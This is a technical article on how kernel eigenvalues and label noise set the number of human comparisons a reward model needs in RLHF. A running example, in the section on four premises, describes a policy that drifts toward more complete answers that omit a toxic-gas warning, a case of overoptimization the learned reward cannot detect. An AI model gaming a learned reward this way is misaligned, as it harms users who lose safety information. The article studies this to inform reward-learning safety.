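# Spectral complexity of human values and the sample efficiency of reward learning

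## Reward models, kernels and eigenvalues

A reward model is trained on human judgements to give each of a language model's responses a score that stands in for how much people value it. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns scores that fit their choices, and the developers then train the language model, called the policy in this setting, to write responses that score highly. Human judgements are the expensive part of this process, so it matters how many a reward model needs.

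Practice offers no single number. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained models on 15 million pairs of answers from a question-and-answer forum, with users' votes standing in for judgements, and then fine-tuned them on three sets of human preferences holding 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples. Those sizes alone don't show whether 7,000 is enough, or enough for what. A post on the forum LessWrong, *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, makes the pessimistic case: if a reward with many dimensions drives behaviour, inferring it from behaviour would take an unreasonable number of samples, and only a reward with few dimensions might be feasible to infer. (The author is confident of the direction and not of the numbers.)

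Counting dimensions is crude, though, because some are easier to learn than others. In kernel regression, a well-understood way of fitting functions to data, the number of examples needed depends on the kernel's eigenvalues and on how the target function is spread over its eigenfunctions. Does the number of human judgements a reward model needs depend in the same way on how human preferences are spread?

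### Learning a score from comparisons

A comparison is one person's judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. To turn comparisons into scores, most developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring y to another response y′ is the logistic function σ of the difference in reward:

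P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training looks for the function r that makes the n observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

L(r) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x_i, y_i⁺) − r(x_i, y_i⁻)),

where y_i⁺ is the response that the person preferred in comparison i and y_i⁻ the one that lost. A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum if the model puts the preferred response two points ahead, 0.69 if it puts the two level, and 2.13 if it puts the preferred one two points behind.

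The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it. Real preferences may not fit any set of scores, for instance when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that in that case training finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest, on average, to the true ones. The average weights each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data, so a kind of pair that people almost never see has almost no influence, however strongly they would feel about it.

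Choices are also noisy. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spelled out one set of assumptions that leads to the logistic formula. Each response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. Label noise is the part of a label that the true reward does not determine. Some of it is carelessness and some is honest disagreement, and the standard method does not separate them. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that fitting a single Bradley–Terry model treats variation between users as noise around a ranking they are all assumed to share.

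Wang and colleagues describe the usual way to build a reward model, which is to replace a language model's last layer with a linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the final token into one number. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes the same construction as a pretrained backbone that extracts features from the text, with a light "reward head" on top. The score is a weighted sum of those features.

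The features are indispensable because comparisons are sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard that compared 130 language models 1.7 million times, or over 26,000 comparisons per model. That is enough data to estimate a separate score for each model. In reward modelling, the items being compared are individual responses. Each response typically appears in one comparison, and the policy will later write responses that no one has compared. A label on one response therefore has to carry over to others, and it matters a great deal which ones.

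### Kernels and the ridge penalty

A kernel is a function K(a, b) that measures how similar two inputs are to a learner, and so how much a label on one affects the prediction for the other. Here, an input is a prompt and a response. A kernel method predicts the value at a new input a as a weighted sum of its similarities to the n training inputs, f(a) = Σ α_i K(a, a_i), and learns by choosing the weights α_i.

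The simplest case is the linear kernel. If each input has a list of features z1, z2 and so on, the kernel multiplies two inputs' features entry by entry and adds up the products: K(z, z′) = z1z1′ + z2z2′ + … For any values of the α_i, the prediction is then a weighted sum of features, f(z) = w1z1 + w2z2 + … A reward head has this same form when the backbone's weights stay fixed during training.

Take an example with two features. Let z1 be how complete an answer is, and z2 whether it discloses a serious hazard, say that two cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed. Measure both from their averages, suppose they are uncorrelated, and let the true reward be

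r = z1 + z2.

Among the responses sampled for labelling, z1 has variance 1 and z2 has variance 0.0001. The variance of z2 could be this small because responses all differ very slightly in how clearly they give the warning, with a standard deviation of 0.01. It could also be this small because only one response in ten thousand omits the warning and loses a full point, in which case 7,000 comparisons, which involve 14,000 responses, would contain one or two omissions. In both cases z2 hardly varies, but the people in this example care about a one-point change in it exactly as much as a one-point change in z1.

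Kernel ridge regression chooses the function f that minimises

(1/n) Σ (f(a_i) − label_i)² + ρ‖f‖².

The left-hand part is the average squared error on the labels, each of which is the true value plus noise. The labels here are numbers, whereas comparisons give yes-or-no answers, which changes some of the details. ‖f‖² measures how heavily f weights the features, and for the linear kernel it is w1² + w2². The ridge penalty, ρ‖f‖², pulls the fitted function towards zero. This helps prevent the learner from fitting noise, since with enough features and no penalty it could reproduce every label exactly, including the noise.

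The penalty shrinks the weight on hazard disclosure far more than the weight on completeness. Suppose labels are unlimited, so that noise averages out. A weight w on a feature with variance v then leaves an error of (1 − w)²v and adds a penalty of ρw². The total is smallest at w = v/(v + ρ). For ρ = 0.01, this is 0.99 for completeness and about 0.01 for hazard disclosure, although both true weights are 1. The same weight incurs the same penalty on either feature, but it removes ten thousand times as much error on completeness. Adding up v/(v + ρ) across features gives the effective dimension, roughly the number of patterns a learner can fit. A smaller ρ would bring the weight on hazard disclosure closer to 1, but with few and noisy labels it would also make the model fit more of the noise.

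### Eigenfunctions and eigenvalues

The variances 1 and 0.0001 are the eigenvalues of the linear kernel in this example. In general, given a kernel and a distribution of data, an eigenfunction is a pattern φ that satisfies

average over b of K(a, b)φ(b) = λφ(a),

and the number λ is its eigenvalue. The left-hand side takes the values of φ across the data and blends them, weighting each by the kernel. Most patterns come out of this blending with a different shape. An eigenfunction comes out with the same shape, only multiplied by λ.

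Substituting φ(z) = z1 into the formula confirms this. The average of (z1z1′ + z2z2′)z1′ over the primed response is z1 times the average of z1′², which is 1, plus z2 times the average of z1′z2′, which is 0 because the features are uncorrelated. The result is z1, so z1 is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1. The same steps with φ(z) = z2 give the eigenvalue 0.0001. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version, in which every kernel amounts to a linear kernel on some list of features, perhaps a very long one. The kernel's eigenvalues are the variances of the data along the principal components of those features, which are the uncorrelated directions into which the features can be split. The list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest is the kernel's spectrum.

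Besides the spectrum, one needs to know the target power, which is the share of the target function's variance that each eigenfunction carries. In the example, the reward has variance 1.0001, of which z2 contributes 0.0001, or about 0.01%. A reward model that has learned z1 but nothing about z2 therefore explains 99.99% of the variance in reward among the sampled responses, and it would score almost perfectly on a test using more responses from the same source.

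A target's spectral complexity is the share of its power that lies on low-eigenvalue patterns. By this measure the reward r = z1 + z2 is very simple, which is awkward because the simplicity comes from hazard disclosure accounting for almost none of the variance. The measure also depends on which responses were sampled, as well as on human values. If half of the sampled responses had left out the warning and lost one point each, z2 would have had a variance and an eigenvalue of 0.25, even with human values unchanged.

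In kernel regression, at least, the error falls at a rate that depends on how the target's power is spread across the kernel's eigenfunctions. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, used the same kernel to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were very similar for the two tasks, but the error fell faster on 0s and 1s because more of the target's power was in the top few eigenfunctions.

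### Four premises

This suggests an argument that a reward model could predict human judgements very well on the responses people have seen, and that a policy trained on it could still ruin something they care about. The argument needs four premises.

1. Reward models learn roughly as kernel methods do.
2. Kernel methods learn low-eigenvalue patterns last.
3. Some of what people value lies on such patterns.
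4. A policy trained on the reward can change the world along them.

The claim that reward models learn like kernel methods is safest when developers train only the reward head. The model is then linear in fixed features, and Sun and colleagues note that training it is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two sets of features. Much of the theory of RLHF assumes this case. Developers usually train the backbone too, and the relevant kernel is then the neural tangent kernel, which treats two inputs as similar if small changes to the network's weights would change its output on both in similar ways. As long as the weights barely move, training the whole network amounts to kernel regression with this fixed kernel. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes this "lazy" regime as the limit of infinitely wide networks and adds that real networks often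 operate far from it. Outside this regime, features adapt during training, the effective kernel shifts towards the target, and the network may then need far fewer examples than the original kernel would.

Fine-tuning is a more favourable case because it starts from a pretrained model and tends to stay close to it. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights and proved a bound on how much the fine-tuned model can then differ from its kernel approximation. Their experiments on a language model with 125 million parameters gave mixed results. On a task of judging grammar, the strongest penalty cut the gap between model and approximation from 1.47 to 1.06 but lowered accuracy from about 80% to 75%. On a task of judging sentiment, a light penalty widened the gap, and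 only stronger ones brought it below its original level.

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) tested 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class and found consistent kernel behaviour in 8 of them. Their criterion was lenient, since the linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. A bigger problem for reward models is that the paper's theorem requires a pretrained model that is already close to solving the task when given a suitable prompt. They note that a model with a randomly initialised head cannot meet this condition, and reward models are normally given a new head.

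None of these experiments trained a reward model. However, the argument only requires that a reward model learn patterns in the same order as a fixed kernel would, not that it match the kernel exactly. There is some evidence from a different field that this order holds. Karkada and colleagues trained small networks on images, in the regime where features adapt, and the networks learned patterns in the order that the theory predicts for kernel regression.

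The premise that kernel methods learn low-eigenvalue patterns last is by far the best supported of the four. Canatar and colleagues derived a formula for the average error of kernel regression with any kernel and data distribution, and it closely matched their experiments on images. Without label noise, the unlearned part of a pattern is always smaller when its eigenvalue is larger. Kernel regression never learns patterns with an eigenvalue of zero, and their contribution to the labels acts as extra noise.

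Mathematics cannot settle whether people's values depend on such patterns, and the running example simply assumes that they do. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) analyze policies trained under a linear reward. In their analysis, recovering the true weights exactly requires responses to vary along every direction in feature space, and they expect real prompts to be too limited for that. So neglected directions probably exist, but people may not care about most of them. However, a direction can also have low variance because it is important. If earlier training has already taught a language model to give the toxic-gas warning nearly every time, its sampled responses will hardly differ in whether they include it.

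The last premise concerns how the policy is optimised once the reward model is finished. Standard RLHF limits how far the policy may move from a reference model. The ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β), where r is the learned reward and a smaller β means harder optimisation. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, stress that a small prediction error on reference responses does not by itself guarantee a good policy, because the exponential can amplify mild errors where the reward is high. Suppose the reward model has learned only z1, and the policy drifts towards answers that are half a point more complete but leave out the warning. The learned reward rises by half a point while the true reward falls by half a point, which is an example of overoptimization.

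But a blind spot causes that drift only if something connects completeness and disclosure. If the two are independent among the reference responses, favouring complete answers leaves the rate of disclosure unchanged. The connection might arise because the rare answers that omit the warning tend to be among the most complete in other respects, or because the policy reaches kinds of answer that the reference model hardly ever writes. The first kind of connection could be so weak in the sampled data that it would barely change either eigenvalue.

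## How eigenvalues set the number of examples needed

The theory is simplest for ordinary regression, where each label is a number rather than a comparison and includes random noise of variance σ². (This σ is unrelated to the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model.) Error is the average squared difference between the learned function and the target on new inputs from the same source. With the target's variance scaled to 1, an error of 0.1 means the learned function fails to explain 10% of that variance.

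### Effective dimension

The effective dimension is the sum, over all patterns, of the fraction that a learner recovers at ridge strength ρ with unlimited labels:

N(ρ) = Σ λ_i/(λ_i + ρ).

A pattern whose eigenvalue is far above ρ adds almost 1 to the sum, and one whose eigenvalue is far below ρ adds almost nothing. The example of completeness and hazard disclosure has an effective dimension of 1.0 at ρ = 0.01, although it has two features. Lowering ρ lets more patterns in, and how many more depends on the spectrum:

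| Ridge strength ρ | Ten eigenvalues of 1, the rest 0 | λ_i = e^(−i) | λ_i = 1/i² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 4.1 | 15.2 |
| 0.0001 | 10.0 | 8.7 | 156.6 |
| 0.000001 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 1,570 |

If only finitely many eigenvalues are non-zero, the effective dimension levels off at their number as ρ shrinks. With exponential decay, each hundredfold reduction in ρ adds between four and five patterns. With λ_i = 1/i², the same reduction multiplies the number of patterns by ten. For a general power law λ_i = i^(−α) with α above 1, the sum is approximately the integral of 1/(1 + ρx^α), and substituting u = ρ^(1/α)x shows that it grows as ρ^(−1/α). In *Optimal Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm*, Caponnetto and De Vito (2007) proved an upper bound of this form and used the effective dimension to decide how ρ should shrink as the number of labels grows.

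All three kinds of spectrum occur in practice. *Distributed Generalized Cross-Validation for Divide-and-Conquer Kernel Ridge Regression and its Asymptotic Optimality* (2016) gives polynomial kernels as an example of finite rank and the Gaussian kernel as an example of exponential decay. The kernel 1 + min(x, z), on single-number inputs, has eigenvalues that follow a power law, falling as 1/i². Power laws deserve the most attention here because *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) lists the neural tangent kernel among the kernels that have them.

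### Missed power against fitted noise

The effective dimension describes only the learner, but the error rate also depends on the target. The argument is shorter for a learner cruder than ridge regression, one that fits the k patterns with the largest eigenvalues and ignores the rest. This learner makes two kinds of error.

A learner that has learned only the first k patterns misses the target's variance in the remaining patterns. Suppose the missed fraction is k^(−s). At s = 1, the first 10 patterns account for 90% of the variance and the first 100 account for 99%. At s = 0.25, the first 10 account for only 44%, and it takes 10,000 patterns to reach 90%.

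It also fits some noise. The learner estimates how strongly each pattern figures in the target by averaging over n labels, and the noise leaves an error of about σ²/n in each estimate. For k patterns this comes to kσ²/n. (The ignored patterns disturb the estimates too, but this adds at most about k/n times the missed power, which is small if there are many more labels than fitted patterns.) The total is

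error(k) = k^(−s) + kσ²/n.

Fitting more patterns lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

k = (sn/σ²)^(1/(1+s)), and error = (1 + s)(sn/σ²)^(−s/(1+s)).

So the best achievable error falls as n^(−s/(1+s)). If s = 1 and σ² = 1, the noise has the same variance as the target. With 10,000 labels, the learner should then fit 100 patterns, and its error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With 40,000 labels, it should fit 200, and its error is 0.01.

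Halving the error therefore took four times as many labels, because both the missed power and the noise term had to be halved. To halve the missed power, k must grow by a factor of 2^(1/s), and to halve the noise term as well, n must grow by twice that factor.

| s | Growth in patterns fitted when the error halves | Labels needed to halve the error | Labels needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
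| 2 | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.25 | 16 times | 32 times | 100,000 times |

Wang and colleagues' preference sets range from 7,000 to 800,000 examples. With scalar labels, going from the smaller number to the larger would divide the error by about 11 at s = 1, but by only 2.6 at s = 0.25.

Targets with very short tails behave almost as if they had a fixed number of parameters. If all the power lies on d patterns, the error is dσ²/n, so doubling the number of labels n halves it. If the missed power falls exponentially as more patterns are included, about ln n patterns are enough, and the error is roughly σ² ln(n)/n. *Kernel ridge vs. principal component regression* (2016) confirms that rates under exponential decay are nearly the same as in finite dimensions.

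The eigenvalues affect this calculation only by setting the order in which the learner fits the patterns, and s measures how well that order suits the target. Someone who knew the target perfectly would instead fit a pattern in full only if its power exceeded σ²/n, the noise that fitting it adds. In the two-feature example, hazard disclosure has a power of 0.0001, so at σ² = 1 it meets this condition only with more than 10,000 labels. A kernel that ranked disclosure first would not reduce that number. With fewer labels, the error in the estimated weight on disclosure would typically be larger than the weight's true value.

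### Where the rate is the best possible

Caponnetto and De Vito proved that ridge regression achieves this rate and that, in a certain sense, no method can beat it. Their theorem assumes two conditions. The capacity condition concerns the kernel and the data, and requires the eigenvalues to fall as i^(−b), so b is the exponent called α above. The source condition concerns the target, and requires that the power on each pattern divided by λ_i^c, summed over all patterns, stay below a fixed bound. A larger c is stricter because it allows less power on patterns with small eigenvalues. Together the two conditions limit the power beyond pattern k to a constant times k^(−bc), so bc corresponds to s.

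By the theorem, the error falls as n^(−bc/(bc+1)) when ρ = n^(−b/(bc+1)), which is the same rate the truncation argument gave. This ρ is also the eigenvalue of pattern k = n^(1/(1+s)), the last one that the cruder learner would fit. Ridge regression in effect truncates gradually, keeping most of each pattern whose eigenvalue is above ρ and little of each pattern whose eigenvalue is below it.

"Best possible" means minimax here: for any learning method and any n, some target that meets the two conditions will leave an error of at least this order. That target could differ for each n, in which case the bound would imply little about any single learning curve. Caponnetto and De Vito therefore also proved that, for any method, there is a fixed target on which the error cannot stay permanently below almost the same rate as n grows. Neither result rules out faster learning by someone who knows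 more about the target and can, for instance, use a kernel whose leading patterns fit it better.

The theorem requires b > 1 and c between 1 and 2, so it covers only targets with s > 1 (at c = 1 the guarantee for ridge regression has an extra logarithmic factor). The upper limit on c reflects a weakness of ridge regression, because the penalty slightly shrinks even the top patterns and leaves an error of order ρ² however little power the target has in its tail. Truncation avoids this error by leaving the top patterns unchanged. The lower limit is a restriction of the proof, and it excludes targets so rough that the penalty term ‖f‖² would be infinite. The source condition itself extends to such targets, and *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* states it for any degree of smoothness down to zero.

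Real spectra also don't have to follow a clean power law. Blanchard and Mücke (2016), in *Kernel regression, minimax rates and effective dimensionality*, studied the same question under much weaker assumptions about how the eigenvalues fall. *Relative Information Gain and Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) derives the same rates for the standard cases of polynomial and exponential decay by a different route, and notes that both are minimax-optimal.

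### When labels contain little noise

Some researchers had reported learning curves that fell considerably faster than this supposedly optimal rate. In *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021) traced the faster curves to data whose labels had no noise. Without noise, n labels can determine roughly n patterns, so the error is about the power beyond pattern n, which is n^(−s). (For ridge regression the exponent again has a ceiling, here 2α.) Halving the error then takes 2^(1/s) times as many labels, which is half the factor in the noisy case but still 16 at s = 0.25.

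With noisy labels and a well-chosen penalty, the same learning curve can show both rates. The error falls quickly at first, then starts to slow roughly when n^(−s) has fallen to σ². At s = 0.25, this would take about 100 million labels if the noise variance were 1% of the target's, but only 16 if it were 50%. Cui and colleagues attribute the slowdown to noise that the learner absorbs into its many low-variance directions. With few labels, this noise does little harm, and the learner fits the high-variance directions well. Later progress has to come from the low-variance directions, where the absorbed noise interferes with learning.

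The slower rate is safer to plan with for human judgements, because they are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that is one point better than another still loses 27% of their comparisons. *Error Scaling Laws for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (2022) found a very similar change of rate when classifiers learn from noisy yes-or-no labels, and observed it on images of handwritten digits.

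Cui and colleagues also measured the exponents on real data, which gives some idea of what s to expect. They estimated α and a source exponent r from the kernel matrix and the labels, and in their notation s = 2αr. The estimate of s is 0.36 with a polynomial kernel and 0.32 with a Gaussian kernel for telling even from odd digits in MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. It is 0.34 for telling T-shirts from coats in Fashion MNIST, and 0.25 for predicting the critical temperature of 21,263 superconducting materials. At the noisy rate, halving the error would take 14 to 17 times as many labels on the image tasks and about 33 times as many on the superconductors.

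All of these values are below 1, outside the range of Caponnetto and De Vito's theorem. Cui and colleagues' formula covers them, although they concede that one step of its derivation is not fully rigorous. The superconductors also show that judging by the spectrum alone can mislead. Their eigenvalues fell fastest, with α = 2.7, so at a small ρ this kernel has the lowest effective dimension of the four. They were still the slowest to learn in terms of s, because so much of the target's power lay outside the leading patterns.

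### Learning in order of eigenvalue

For planning a labelling budget, the average error for a particular target at a particular n is more useful than a rate, which gives the slope of a learning curve but not its height. A minimax rate also describes the worst target in a class, not the particular one being learned. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) derived a formula for the average error in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* and split it into a contribution from each eigenfunction. They used two approximations, one based on the effect of adding one more example and the other on a method from statistical physics, and both gave the same formula.

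Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, found a simpler way to write the result. With the ridge strength ρ as defined earlier, one solves

Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ) + nρ/κ = n

for the number κ. On average, the learner then recovers the fraction

L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ)

of pattern i. This is the formula for unlimited labels with κ in place of ρ. A shortage of labels thus acts like a heavier ridge penalty. As n grows, κ falls, and it sinks past one eigenvalue after another. The learner has about half of a pattern when κ equals its eigenvalue, and nearly all of it when κ is ten or more times smaller.

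If v_i² is the target's power on pattern i, the expected error on new, equally noisy labels is

[Σ (1 − L_i)² v_i² + σ²] × n/(n − Σ L_i²).

The sum in the bracket is the power the learner has not recovered, and the factor outside the bracket accounts for the noise the learner has fitted. The bracket adds label noise to the unrecovered power, so patterns with an eigenvalue of zero act as extra noise.

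Because L_i rises with λ_i, kernel regression learns patterns with larger eigenvalues first. Bordelon and colleagues proved a slightly stronger result within their approximation, that one more example always removes a larger percentage of the error on a pattern with a larger eigenvalue. When many patterns share an eigenvalue, the learner acquires them together, so learning proceeds in stages. One of their simulations used a Gaussian kernel and random 20-dimensional inputs, with 20 patterns of the first degree and 210 of the second. With a small ridge penalty, the error dropped sharply near 20 examples and again near 210. A larger penalty smoothed out these drops.

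The penalty can also limit learning. If ρ is large compared with the value κ would have without a penalty, then κ stays close to ρ and more labels hardly change what the learner recovers. Simon and colleagues describe this as a regularisation-limited regime, in contrast to a data-limited one, and show that stopping a network's training early has much the same effect as a large ρ. A learning curve can therefore flatten because the penalty was too strong or the training too short for the learner to pick up low-eigenvalue patterns, even though the labels contain more information about them.

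Canatar and colleagues describe the target by its cumulative power C(k), the share of its power on the first k patterns. The missed power k^(−s) is then 1 − C(k). If two targets share a kernel and a data distribution, and one has a higher C(k) at every k, then without label noise it also has the lower error, relative to its variance, at every n. Canatar and colleagues call this task-model alignment because it measures how well a kernel suits a task. In the two-feature example, C(1) is 99.99%, so by this measure the linear kernel suits the reward almost perfectly.

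### A fixed budget

Setting ρ = 0 in the equation for κ leaves Σ L_i = n. This is a special case of a conservation law that Simon and colleagues proved without the approximations behind the rest of the theory. They define a pattern's learnability as how far the learned function overlaps with the pattern when that pattern is the target. For an eigenfunction, it lies between 0 and 1. The learnabilities of any complete set of independent patterns sum to exactly n if there is no ridge penalty, and to less than n if there is one. In a small test with ten points on a circle, the learnabilities of the ten eigenfunctions always summed to the number of training points, exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide neural networks.

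So with n labels, the learnabilities of all the patterns add up to at most n, and the kernel determines how that total is divided among them. Raising one pattern's eigenvalue can only increase that pattern's learnability and reduce the learnability of the others.

With the spectrum λ_i = 1/i², 100 noiseless labels and no penalty, the learnabilities sum to (π/√κ − 1)/2. Setting this sum to 100, the number of labels, gives 1/√κ ≈ 64, so pattern i has a learnability of 1/(1 + (i/64)²). Pattern 10 is 98% learned, pattern 64 is 50% learned, pattern 100 is 29% learned and pattern 640 is 1% learned. The first 64 patterns account for about half of the total learnability, and the rest is spread over the later patterns in decreasing amounts.

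Suppose that hazard disclosure is one of many features in a spectrum like this. Its eigenvalue of 0.0001 would make it pattern 100. Learning half of it would take about 157 noiseless labels, and learning 90% would take about 470. Both are far fewer than the 10,000 labels needed for the signal in disclosure just to match the noise at σ² = 1, so most of the difficulty in this case comes from the noise. Removing the ridge penalty doesn't help with noisy labels. For this spectrum the factor n/(n − Σ L_i²) is about 2 at any n, so fitted noise adds roughly σ² to the error however many labels one collects. Cui and colleagues found the same plateau in error in their unpenalised experiments.

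A few labels can even be worse than none. Simon and colleagues showed that if the target consists of a single pattern and there is no noise or penalty, the error at first rises with n whenever

λ_i < Σ λ_j²/(2 Σ λ_j).

For λ_i = 1/i² the right-hand side is 0.33, so this happens for every pattern except the first. It happens because the learner wrongly attributes the variation in a few labels to patterns with larger eigenvalues. Similarly, if an answer scores low because it lacks a safety warning, a reward model might attribute the score to the answer's length or tone.

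A rule that is easy to state can still take many examples to learn. The parity problem asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Simon and colleagues derived a lower bound on the number of examples needed to learn parity with any kernel that depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them. The bound doubles with each additional bit. For strings of 31 bits, getting the squared error below a quarter of the target's variance takes at least 537 million examples. Parity therefore has very high spectral complexity for a common kind of kernel, and there is no obvious reason why the same could not be true of some rules that people care about.

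### Tests on image data

The average-case formula assumes that the kernel's features can be replaced by independent Gaussian features with matching variances. This is not strictly true, and so far researchers have mostly used images to test whether it matters.

Bordelon and colleagues treated 8,000 MNIST digits as the entire distribution. They computed the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the kernel matrix for all 8,000, projected the labels onto the eigenvectors, and put the results into the formula. The formula then predicts the error after training on any smaller subset, without fitting anything to the learning curve. The predictions matched the total error for both kernel regression with a neural tangent kernel and an actual neural network.

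Canatar and colleagues repeated the exercise with a Gaussian kernel on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The two spectra were similar but the cumulative powers were very different, and the theory predicted both learning curves. It also predicted that the error would rise to a peak before falling when they added label noise with a variance of 0.5. The peak came entirely from variation between training sets, and a stronger penalty can reduce it.

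Simon and colleagues found good agreement between theory and experiment on two-class tasks from the same image sets, using networks with four hidden layers of 500 units. In one experiment, the theory stayed accurate for networks as narrow as 20 units. They did not test larger data sets or more realistic architectures. For those they cite *More Than a Toy* (2022), which found excellent agreement between closely related equations and kernel regression on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using neural tangent kernels from ResNets, a widely used type of image network.

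Cui and colleagues tested slopes instead. They estimated the exponents from the spectrum and the labels, used them to predict the slopes, and compared the predictions with measured learning curves. The agreement was very good, though some of the comparisons were not very demanding. When s is as small as 0.25, the noisy and noiseless rates are 0.20 and 0.25, and on the superconductor data they could not clearly tell which rate they were seeing.

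Most of these predictions require the kernel matrix for a large data set and the true labels for all of it, and anyone who has both could train the model instead. Karkada and colleagues removed part of this requirement for the kind of kernel that the parity result concerns. They predicted the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions using only the covariance matrix of the raw data.

Their approximation splits the data into principal components z1, z2 and so on, with variances γ1, γ2 and so on. The eigenfunctions are then close to polynomials in these components. Each polynomial's eigenvalue is the product of the variances of its components, counting repeats, times a constant c that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree. For example, z1 has the eigenvalue c₁γ1, z1z3 has c₂γ1γ3, and the square of z1, suitably adjusted, has c₂γ1². They proved this for Gaussian data in two limiting cases and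 found it accurate on several sets of real images.

Karkada and colleagues used these eigenvalues and an estimate of the target's power on each polynomial to predict learning curves for tasks such as telling cars from trucks or dogs from frogs. On small ImageNet pictures, they used artificial targets from linear to quartic and predicted how many examples each would take to reach an error of 0.5. The predictions were right about the actual numbers as well as the slopes, from about ten examples to about ten thousand. When they assumed instead that the data varied equally in all directions, the predicted curves were quite different.

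Under the product rule, conditional values that depend on features that hardly vary would be learned late. For example, people might care about a toxic-gas warning only when the question is about mixing products. The relevant pattern is then a product of two features, and its eigenvalue is much lower than that of the warning alone, within the range where the approximation works.

It is unclear how far the result carries over to text. Karkada and colleagues report that the approximation works best when the data are roughly Gaussian, and that it gets progressively worse from photographs to images of house numbers, MNIST digits and tabular data. Data with rare events are very far from Gaussian. If one answer in ten thousand omits a warning, about nine out of ten samples of 1,000 answers contain no omission, so their labels give no information about how bad an omission is. An average over all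 possible samples is therefore a poor guide to any one of them.

Small eigenvalues slowed learning much less in the networks with adapting features that Karkada and colleagues trained. When these networks trained on a steady stream of fresh examples, the time needed to learn a pattern grew as one over the square root of its eigenvalue. For a network in the lazy regime, it should grow as one over the eigenvalue itself. A pattern with an eigenvalue 10,000 times smaller would therefore need about 100 times as much training instead of 10,000 times as much.

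Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on human preferences that compares a measured spectrum with a reward model's learning curve. The nearest work is theoretical. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) assumed that rewards fit a kernel and that a learner sees only which of two courses of action a person prefers. They proved that the learned policy's value approaches that of the best policy, and they bounded the total shortfall during learning. Higuchi and colleagues analysed how neural reward models learn features when the target depends on only one direction in the data, which they call a single-index setting.

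A direct test would be feasible, since the method Bordelon and colleagues used on digits needs only a kernel matrix and labels. But it would reveal little about the tail. Estimating a pattern's power from n noisy labels leaves an uncertainty of around σ²/n, so with 10,000 scalar labels and σ² = 1, one could not tell a power of 0.0001 from zero. The test would measure the leading patterns fairly well but could easily miss hazard disclosure.

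## What changes when the data are pairwise comparisons

The formulas above assume that people give each response a number. A comparison instead gives one bit about a pair of responses. Most of the theory still applies, with the same sums over eigenvalues, but the eigenvalues now describe differences between responses to the same prompt. A label also provides less information the more obvious the choice was.

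### A kernel on pairs

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) lists the features of response y to prompt x. The difference in reward between two responses is then

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = w · δ, where δ = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′).

The weights are the same as before, so a learner can treat the whole pair as one input with features δ. Multiplying the feature differences of two pairs entry by entry and adding up the products gives a kernel on pairs. In terms of the original kernel K, it is

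K_pair((a, a′), (b, b′)) = K(a, b) + K(a′, b′) − K(a, b′) − K(a′, b).

Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause used this dueling kernel to learn from comparisons in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*. Under it, the pairs (a, a′) and (b, b′) are similar if a resembles b and a′ resembles b′, and opposite if a resembles b′ and a′ resembles b. If a and a′ are nearly identical, the kernel is close to zero whatever the other pair is, so a label on that pair barely affects predictions for other pairs. A reward has the same norm under either kernel, so the ridge penalty doesn't change. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) applies the same construction to very wide neural networks.

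Every function built from this kernel is a difference between two scores, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Lei and Shi (2023), in *Pairwise Ranking with Gaussian Kernels*, studied a broader kernel that only requires the prediction to change sign when the two items are swapped. It allows cycles but leaves more patterns to learn. Their learning rates don't translate directly to reward models, because the rates are derived for data in which each item has its own label, so that n labelled items yield n(n − 1) pairs.

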